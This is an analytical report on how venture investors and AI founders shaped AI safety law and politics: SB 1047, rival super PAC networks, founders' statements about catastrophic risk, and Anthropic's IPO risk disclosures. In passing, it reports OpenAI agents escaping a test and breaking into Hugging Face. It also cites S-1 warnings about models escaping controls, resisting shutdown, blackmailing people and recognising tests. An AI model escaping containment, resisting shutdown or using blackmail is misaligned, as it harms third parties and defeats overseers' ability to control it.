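The bill SB 1047 is the best test of a16z's influence on AI safety law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it didn't help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

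a16z (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The firm also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The start-up programme Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that they would have to lie knowingly under oath. The venture industry's trade association sent its own objections in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).

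In an interview published by a16z, Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, predicted that most start-ups would leave California and that legal risk would crush open-source AI research. He called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". If a safety plan cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.2% to a $1 billion one, so the burden would be heavier for the smallest developers covered. But the bill would not have covered a start-up training a $5 million model.

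Midha's point about open source is harder to dismiss. Many start-ups build products on models that larger developers release for free. If those developers could be sued over what other people did with their models, they might stop releasing them, which would hurt the start-ups even though the bill didn't cover them. a16z had a direct interest in this because it had led a funding round for Mistral, a French lab known for open models.

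Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) weakened its case by exaggerating. Lovely's *Lies and deception* examined the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Legislators later lowered the standard to reasonable care. a16z also said that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, but the final version applied only to copies that the developer still controlled.

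Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after the legislature had passed it. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) called a16z's campaign against the bill a "winning crusade". a16z helped spread the arguments, but OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. So did House Science Committee Democrats, who wrote that the standards and tests developers would need were still badly underdeveloped. Newsom's stated objection was almost the opposite of a16z's. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He may have had other reasons, but no public evidence shows that he would have signed the bill without a16z's opposition.

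### Two rival campaign networks

In August 2025 a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Together they gave $116 million to all political causes over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among Leading the Future's largest donors.

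The network's advertising seldom discussed AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the network copied Fairshake, which had won races in 2024 by running advertisements about whatever voters cared about. In Texas, one advertisement praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China", but it didn't mention AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). Voters who elect a candidate after seeing such advertisements haven't endorsed the donors' views on AI.

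Supporters of stricter rules responded with Public First, a network linked to a nonprofit called Public First Action. Journalists widely but wrongly reported that Anthropic was paying for the network's campaign advertisements. Its first gift to the nonprofit could not be used to influence elections, Transformer found in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic (2026) later announced a second gift, bringing the total to $40 million, and said that neither could be used to influence the election of any candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

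Anthropic's money can still help the electoral side indirectly. If it pays for public education that other donors would have funded, their money can go to campaigns instead. Such a nonprofit must also keep election work below roughly half of its spending, so each dollar it spends on education allows up to about another dollar for elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in ten days. The organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other network's spending.

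The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's spending total from the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and more government oversight |
| Known backers | a16z's founders, the Brockmans | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic through restricted gifts to the nonprofit |
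| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Other counts are lower. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The counts probably differ because some include a network's spending on staff, research and advertising that names no candidate.

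### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future opposed only one candidate in the primaries, Alex Bores, a New York legislator. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires frontier labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The network spent more than $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Safety groups spent more than $19 million to support him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026 by about four points.

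It is hard to say whether Bores lost because of the $8 million. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks had brought him national publicity and, eventually, more money than Leading the Future spent.

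The donors may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this seat. Fairshake had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio, and many people credit it with making Congress friendlier to cryptocurrency. A legislator who quietly drops a bill for fear of the same treatment leaves no public record, so this effect could be real but hard to detect. Lasher, who won in New York, did not seem frightened. He also campaigned on AI safety, supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take instructions from either AI company.

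Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the money bought in November

Most of Leading the Future's 41 winners were likely to win anyway. If each of the 48 candidates it backed had started with an 85% chance, about 41 would have won even if the money had no effect. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Public First backed fewer candidates, so its lower success rate isn't evidence that it spent its money less effectively.

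The effect of money is easier to see in primaries, because few voters know the candidates. In Montana, one of the network's committees spent $877,000 on advertisements for Aaron Flint, who won the Republican nomination by 30 points. His opponent told the *Los Angeles Times* that no grassroots candidate could compete with such sums. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Flint lost the general election, although the network spent another $590,428 on him.

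The network often backed favourites, even in primaries. Two of its Senate choices, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, were frontrunners when it announced its support, as Fox News reported in *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. In Illinois it spent more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won with help from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups too, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. When several groups support the same candidate, none of them can easily show that its money decided the race.

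The candidate it backed most heavily in a competitive general-election race lost. Its Republican arm, American Mission, and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In Ohio, Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat.

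Voters' dislike of AI limited what either network could achieve. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats also did well across the country, partly for other reasons. After looking at 35 elections, Fortune (2026) had already concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought it was too early to tell.

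### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other labs did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later, ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

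All four men had money at stake. Amodei's ordinary shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion when the company listed two months later. Altman's company, OpenAI, needed to raise tens of billions of dollars. Musk and Zuckerberg control companies that compete with both labs and spend heavily on data centres.

A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading labs. They would keep their customers while spending less to compete, and new competitors would find it harder to match them. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products for this reason. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a lab that sincerely wants more time for safety work has reason to ask for a common rule. Musk, whose lab was smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, also supported a slowdown, which suggests that the leaders weren't the only ones who wanted one.

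a16z gains if AI companies grow quickly, but patients would also gain if AI produced new medicines sooner. Andreessen's financial stake is a reason to check his claims about those benefits, but it doesn't make them false. The same is true of Amodei's stake and his claims about danger, though some critics call such warnings marketing.

The details of a proposal are a better guide to whom it protects. A fixed limit on computing power or a small number of licences would favour whoever already had the most. A rule that let any lab proceed once it passed a published safety test would protect incumbents less, provided smaller labs could afford the test. Embedded evaluators mainly burden the labs that accept them. If evaluators can report their findings to the public or a regulator, they also help outsiders check a founder's warnings.

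### Have investors changed the law?

Investors who opposed state laws won at most a delay in California. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Industry lobbying may have helped weaken both laws.

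In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to block states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Trump later ordered federal agencies to challenge some state laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override them. Investors had allies inside the administration by then, but Trump also had his own reasons for wanting a national policy, including competition with China. After the midterms the two campaign networks were still fighting over whether Congress should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

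Candidates don't always support the policies of the donors who back them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. The donors also spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta of California, who emphasised innovation and competitiveness. His position is closer to what they wanted, but he may have held it before they spent the money.

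The donors' money could still matter when the new Congress meets. A federal law must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so donors who want to block one need far fewer legislators on their side than donors who want to pass one. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Wiener both won House seats with help from Public First, and the donors will find them harder to win over. To show that the money changed votes, researchers would have to compare legislators who changed position after receiving support with similar legislators who received none.

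## Does raising money make founders less candid about risk?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that AI could lead to human extinction, and both have raised tens of billions of dollars. Fundraising evidently hasn't silenced them, but it may still affect who ends up running frontier labs, how worried those people are, and how much of that worry they share with outsiders.

### Three explanations

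If founders who raise a lot of money sound less worried about catastrophic risk than other experts do, the reason may be that investors selected founders who were already optimistic, without anyone changing their mind or hiding anything. A researcher who expects advanced AI to end in disaster probably won't start a lab, and one who says so in a pitch may not get the money.

Founders may instead come to believe what serves their interests. Someone who has recruited their friends, accepted billions of dollars and promised fast growth has strong motives to conclude that the danger is manageable. If they did, they would be sincere and would say the same thing in private.

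Founders may also say less than they believe. A founder might tell a colleague that the chance of catastrophe is 20% but tell legislators only that the technology carries risks.

These explanations predict different things. If investors select optimists, founders' views should be about the same before and after their first funding round, and more optimistic than those of equally well-informed people who never sought money. If money changes beliefs, founders' private estimates of the risk should fall after a round closes, most of all for founders with the largest stakes. If founders hold back, they should express more alarm in private messages than in speeches, and speak more freely once they have sold their shares.

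To tell these apart, researchers would need dated records of what founders thought in private, such as annual anonymous surveys or emails that courts release. They could also compare founders who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Almost none of this exists for AI labs, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary small businesses and from public statements.

### How optimistic founders are

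Most people who start or buy a business think it will succeed. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analyses a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had become business owners, typically about a year earlier. Respondents gave the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and then the odds for any business like theirs.

On average, the 2,994 business owners rated their chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third said their success was certain, and 81% put their odds at 7 out of 10 or better. Earlier research suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last more than five years under the same owner. Some of the owners may have had good reason for confidence, but the poorly prepared were about as optimistic as the well prepared. Education, experience, starting capital and the other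 factors the researchers examined explained only about 1% of the differences in stated odds.

Cooper and colleagues suspected that the owners had talked themselves into some of this confidence. Psychologists have found that people often exaggerate the attractions of an option after choosing it, and these owners had committed their savings and a median of at least 60 hours a week. If that's right, founders do come to believe what suits them. But Cooper and colleagues surveyed the owners only once, after they had committed themselves, so the results can't show whether the owners had been just as confident beforehand.

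In *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Landier and Thesmar (2009) studied how founders' optimism affects the way they borrow. In an earlier version, Landier and Thesmar (2006) argued that selection is probably the largest source of this optimism. Suppose ten people each have an idea with a 30% chance of success. Five put the chance at 10% and five at 50%, so they are right on average. If each would leave a good job only for a chance above 40%, only the five optimists start companies. The founders' average estimate is 20 points too high, even though nobody's estimate has changed.

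If this reasoning is right, people who give up better jobs should be more optimistic, because only great confidence would make them leave. Founders should also be more optimistic about new ideas, which are harder to judge. Landier and Thesmar checked both predictions against official surveys of French founders from 1994 and 1998, matched with the tax records of 39,540 firms. Better-educated founders and those developing their own idea were more likely to expect too much, while people who had taken over an existing firm were less likely to. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave up excellent jobs to build something nobody had built, so we should expect strong selection for optimism among them too.

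Many French founders were not overoptimistic. When Landier and Thesmar compared founders' forecasts with sales, at least 24% of founders had done better than they expected and at least 12% had done worse, whichever cut-off for growth the researchers used. Some founders' errors persisted three years later, which suggests lasting differences between people rather than a mood that fades once the business is running.

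Founders who expected too much also relied more on short-term loans. To see why, suppose a founder borrows €100 for a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad project has an 80% chance of earning nothing in its first year, but whoever controls the firm can then switch to a cautious plan worth €120. With a short-term loan, the lender takes over if the firm can't repay after that year. The lender has a 40% chance of taking over, which is worth €48 on average. It therefore needs only €52 on average from the other 60% of cases, and can break even by asking for a repayment of about €87.

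A founder who is certain of success takes the short-term loan, because it means repaying €87 soon instead of €100 later. A realist sees a 40% chance of losing the firm with that loan. With the long-term loan, the realist could switch to the cautious plan, repay €100 and keep €20, so a realist who dislikes risk prefers the long-term loan.

According to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, optimistic founders with short-term debt also tended to perform better, because a lender who gains control can force them to adapt the business. Frontier labs have mostly sold shares rather than taken short-term loans. But venture contracts often give investors more control if a company does badly, and a confident founder may sign one without expecting that term to matter.

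Investors have a good reason to correct a founder who is too optimistic about profits, because they would lose money too, but they have much less reason to correct one who underestimates harm to the public.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how AI founders' own estimates of risk change when they raise money. The closest is *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's largest companies publicly say about AI risks. It estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, which doesn't fit the view that the companies with the most at stake in AI say the least about its dangers. However, few companies mentioned misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend), and corporate documents reveal little about what a founder privately thinks.

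### Why investors can ignore public harm

In a hypothetical example, an investor puts 1 unit of money into a venture that has a 10% chance of returning 100 units and otherwise returns nothing. The venture also has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm to people outside it.

Investor's expected gain: 0.10 × 100 − 1 = 9

Society's expected gain: 9 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −41

The investor expects to gain 9 while society as a whole expects to lose 41. If the harm were a million instead of 1,000, the investor would still expect to gain 9.

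The calculation leaves out the venture's benefits to customers and others, which could be large. If innovators keep only 2% of the value they create, as Andreessen's manifesto suggested, a return of 100 implies 5,000 of total value, and society's expected gain is 449. So we can't tell from an investor's expected profit whether a venture is good or bad for everyone else.

Liability would close the gap if investors expected to pay enough of the damage. In this example, paying 180 of the 1,000 would reduce the investor's expected gain to zero. But shareholders normally can't lose more than they put in. Suppose the harm happens only if the venture succeeds, and a court then takes the whole company to compensate the victims. The investor still has a 5% chance of collecting 100 and expects to gain 4. If the harm happens only when the venture fails, the company has nothing left for the court to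 take, so the investor still expects to gain 9.

A law could get around this by requiring the company to fully insure itself before releasing anything. Fair insurance would cost 50, so the venture couldn't afford it without first reducing the chance of harm to below 0.9%. This could work for damage on the scale of an oil spill, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to claim.

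Regulation doesn't depend on anyone paying for the harm afterwards. A regulator could forbid the release until the company had shown that the chance of harm was below 0.9%. But nobody can yet estimate a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe that precisely.

Concern for reputation best deters small, frequent harms that people can trace to a company. A lab that keeps leaking customers' data will lose customers, and its investors will notice. But to close the gap in the example, the fear of scandal would have to cut the prize from 100 to 10. Concern for reputation also does little to prevent a disaster that gives no warning, because customers leave only after the harm is done.

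Investors would also die if humanity went extinct, so they have a personal reason to care about the risk. But if other investors would supply the money anyway, refusing to invest makes nobody much safer, including the investor who refuses.

An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to turn away a founder for admitting that outsiders might get hurt, unless the admission makes lawsuits, regulation or resignations more likely. Founders therefore have more to lose by being frank with legislators, employees and customers than with a venture fund.

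Jaan Tallinn thinks candour makes fundraising harder. In the 2025 online discussion of his investments, he said that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a venture does more good than harm) handicaps venture capitalists and technologists who need to raise money. He gave this as one reason so many of them deny that AI could cause extinction.

Tallinn thought another reason mattered more. He couldn't remember anyone worrying that a start-up outside AI might do more harm than good, so investors aren't used to asking about it. He recalled an event in San Francisco where leading chief executives said they wanted to create lots of externalities, meaning effects on people outside a deal, as though such effects could only be good. If he's right, most people in venture capital have picked up a habit of optimism from companies that rarely endangered anyone, and aren't hiding a belief in extinction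 risk.

Tallinn's remark about fundraising is an experienced investor's impression, and he didn't name a founder whom investors had turned down for this reason. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety and still found backers, though Tallinn himself was the most important of them at first. Investors may see little reason to back a founder who says "I don't know whether my company should exist", but may be persuaded by one who says "AI is dangerous, so a careful company should build it".

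### Do warnings attract investors?

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe help AI companies raise money. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, made this argument after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, Burry described such calls as "self-serving" because they would hold back competitors, and said claims of danger could provide useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sold shares to the public.

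The argument is stronger than it may sound, and it doesn't require the founders to be lying. A model that could threaten humanity must be very capable, and a very capable model could be worth trillions of dollars. Warnings about future models also do little to deter people from using today's. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI's current flagship, Astra, was not an existential threat, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

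In the example above, suppose a warning convinces the investor that the venture's chance of success is 12% rather than 10%. The investor's expected gain rises from 9 to 11, and the investor still bears none of the harm. But if the same warning also leads the investor to expect rules that would halve the prize, the expected gain falls to 5. Whether warnings attract money therefore depends on how much they raise investors' estimates of the chance of success and how much they lower the prize investors expect.

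Several academic critics have made related claims. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies and investors can use the risks they describe to present building AGI as a moral duty. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) says that chief executives' public fears are likely to serve corporate tactics for competitive advantage. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that talk of a takeover by superintelligence distracts the public and regulators from the power AI companies already have, and that an investment bubble makes the distraction worse. These claims concern what the warnings do for the industry, and don't show that investors put in more money because of them.

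*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's success drew investment into AI, and the faster progress that followed made more people worry. If so, the investment helped to cause the warnings rather than resulting from them.

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test, because Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace on the same weekend. If warnings were what drew investors, OpenAI and Anthropic should both have benefited. Two months after that weekend, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its listing and the private sale to its suppliers, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 2 November that OpenAI had fallen short of its fundraising goals.

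The companies' accounts explain the difference better. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, WGCU reports. OpenAI had revenue of $12.4 billion, and Financial Express gives operating losses that add up to $21.6 billion. The companies calculate profit differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. In early October OpenAI disclosed that its annualised revenue was well below what it had been reporting, and AI shares fell sharply afterwards, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO raises $94 billion at $83 a share*.

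This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. Anthropic might have sold its shares for somewhat less if Amodei had never described AI as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz, at least, didn't need warnings to persuade it to invest, since the firm bought a large stake in OpenAI while its own co-founder dismissed the idea that AI could kill everyone.

Altman also had a more immediate reason to speak up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint reports that he called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. After such an accident, a company would find it hard to stay silent about risk, whatever its investors preferred.

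Better evidence should become available now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. Researchers could see whether the price rises or falls when Amodei publishes a warning, after allowing for movements in other AI stocks. If Burry is right, the price should usually rise. Researchers would have to leave out days when the company also released a model or reported its results.

Anthropic's founders also had a personal interest in the share price. They sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the listing at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. This gave them a motive to make Anthropic sound valuable in any way that worked and to avoid anything that might scare buyers away.

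### What Altman and Amodei have said

If raising money made founders quieter about risk, Altman and Amodei should have become quieter as their companies grew. The table lists some of their statements with the funding rounds nearest in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, quotes two of the early statements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites two others by Altman, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reproduces the 2023 statement that both men signed.

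| Date | Statement | Funding around that time | Source of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | OpenAI starts that December with $1bn in pledges | *An International Agreement* |
| January 2023 | Altman: the worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Microsoft's commitments reach about $13bn that year | *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* |
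| May 2023 | Both: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Spark Capital leads a round for Anthropic that year | *Strategic Preemption* |
| 2023 | Amodei: a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization | As above | *An International Agreement* |
| September 2024 | Altman: AGI will fix the climate and bring other "astounding triumphs" | OpenAI raises $6.6bn the next month | *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* |
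| May 2025 | Altman: having to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous for America's lead | OpenAI had announced a $40bn round in March | Senate testimony |
| September 2025 | Amodei: a 25% chance that things go really badly | Anthropic had raised $13bn two weeks earlier | Interview with Axios |
| September 2026 | Altman: even a 10% chance of killing everyone this decade is unacceptable | OpenAI had raised $122bn in March and was about to seek more | Financial Express |
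| September 2026 | Amodei: labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Anthropic lists its shares in November | Financial Express |

Amodei's estimate didn't fall as Anthropic became more valuable. It was also high compared with other experts' estimates. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If Amodei was understating his real view, he must have been more pessimistic than most of the field.

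Altman's statements are harder to interpret because none includes an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. In 2015 he ranked AI among the threats to humanity, in 2023 he described a worst case, and in 2026 he said which risks nobody should take. When Fortune asked him about the 10% figure, he said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at such a number, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*. His private estimate could therefore have risen or fallen over those eleven years without contradicting anything in the table.

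Altman's views on regulation did change. In May 2023 he told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and two years later he told senators that requiring approval would be disastrous. This is the sort of change investors would have wanted, and by then OpenAI was raising far more money. But Donald Trump had also returned to office promising lighter rules, and DeepSeek's model had made America's lead over China look smaller. Altman may have responded to either, or learned something that made him think licensing wouldn't work.

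In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), published in September, Altman said he would put safety before profit, telling investors "I'm sorry" and making a decision "extremely against your financial interest", Mint reports. The promise was fairly easy to make at the time, since OpenAI's finance chief had told employees that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. A better test of his candour would be what he tells investors when OpenAI badly needs their money.

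Altman was still warning about risk in November, when OpenAI was trying to raise more money. On the day Anthropic set its share price, he said the race to build more powerful AI could encourage companies to take too much risk. He also doubted whether OpenAI and Anthropic understood each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. His remarks were frank about his own company, but they also cast doubt on a rival that was about to sell more than $80 billion of stock.

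A timeline like this can't show whether raising money changed either man's views. AI became much more capable between 2015 and 2026, so a founder with no investors might also have become more alarmed. The timeline also leaves out thousands of other things they said, and a different choice of quotations could make either of them look more or less consistent. It covers only two people, both of whom run labs that raised the money. Founders who failed to raise money because they were frank about risk wouldn't be famous enough to appear in it.

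Statements by employees help a little to answer this question, because many employees own shares but don't have to raise money. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another employee, who stayed, publicly put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Financial Express. Owning shares evidently doesn't keep everyone quiet, but the employees who did keep quiet may have been less worried, or more afraid for their jobs and shares.

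### Amodei's memo on Gulf investors

The best private record of how a founder weighed money against his principles is a Slack message about funding, not extinction. In it, Amodei told Anthropic's staff on 20 July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that the deals would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it.

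Amodei had argued in public that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) notes that Anthropic had also ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. In the memo, Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He added that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

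Qatar's sovereign fund joined the $13 billion round that Anthropic (2025) announced six weeks later. MGX of Abu Dhabi helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic closes 30 billion Series G at 380 billion valuation* (2026). Both funds invested again in May, as GIC and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in 65bln funding round* show. The announcements don't include the amount either fund invested, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could have managed without them.

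In the memo, Amodei still regarded taking money from Gulf governments as a real drawback, and he took it anyway, so the need for capital seems to have changed what he was willing to do rather than his opinion of those governments. He was franker with his staff than with the public, which learned of the decision only through a leak. That is some evidence of holding back, though companies rarely announce whom they plan to ask for money, and Anthropic did name the Qatari fund once its round had closed.

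Amodei justified the decision by the need to stay at the frontier. A founder could likewise justify softening a warning that threatened a funding round by arguing that a less careful lab would otherwise take the lead. There is no public record of Amodei softening a warning for this reason.

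## What have AI companies told stock-market investors about catastrophic risk?

Before its November 2026 listing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own tests might miss a dangerous model. Investors still bought more shares, at a higher price, than the company had first planned. OpenAI postponed its listing and has not published an S-1.

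### Why an S-1 is unusual evidence

An S-1 carries much more legal risk than an essay or a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document misstates a material fact or misleads them by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Anthropic had not disclosed a serious danger, and its shares had fallen from $83 to $41.50 when the danger became known. The buyers of its 980 million shares could have claimed about $41 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison, and it lets the company say it warned buyers if something goes wrong, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

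This explains why Anthropic would warn about a model that escapes its controls and damages a customer's systems. Extinction is different because no shareholders would survive to sue. For events that may never happen, American courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect on the company, and a shareholder can't lose more than the share is worth. A 1% chance of extinction costs the owner of an $83 share 83 cents on average, the same as a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

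The lawyers probably had a more practical reason to mention extinction. Anthropic's leaders had discussed it in public for years, so a prospectus that left it out might have looked misleading. Fear of extinction may also lead customers and regulators to act in ways that hurt the company's sales, long before anyone knows whether the fear is justified.

### The September draft and the October filing

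Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft S-1 confidentially, which lets the regulator review the document before the public sees it. In early September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would turn "we might cause the end of civilization" into a risk factor. Reuters saw a draft later that month, and Wang and Soni (2026) described it in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, and CBS News covered that version in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

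| Document | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share on risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, seen in September | About 80 | 261 | 31% | Wang and Soni |
| Anthropic's public S-1, 26 October | 93 | 335 | 28% | CBS News |
| SpaceX's prospectus | About 38 | 277 | 14% | Wang and Soni |

The Reuters totals cover only the main body of each document, but the 335 pages may include other material. The lower percentage in October therefore doesn't mean Anthropic cut its warnings. Both versions include the language about existential risk, resisting shutdown and blackmail.

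The length of a risk-factors section is also a poor measure of how candid a company is about catastrophic risk. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* described the 80 pages in Anthropic's draft filing as being about risks from the technology, but a risk-factors section covers anything that could hurt the business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts the public version at more than 70,000 words. Anthropic warned there about competition, the loss of key staff, protests against data centres and its dependence on Taiwanese chip factories. It also considered what would happen if people came to see Claude as sentient and its work as "digital slavery".

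SpaceX is the nearest available comparison because it owns xAI, but it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called AI an existential threat since 2014, so a belief on his part that AI is safe can't explain the company's shorter list.

### Shutdown, blackmail and tests that models recognise

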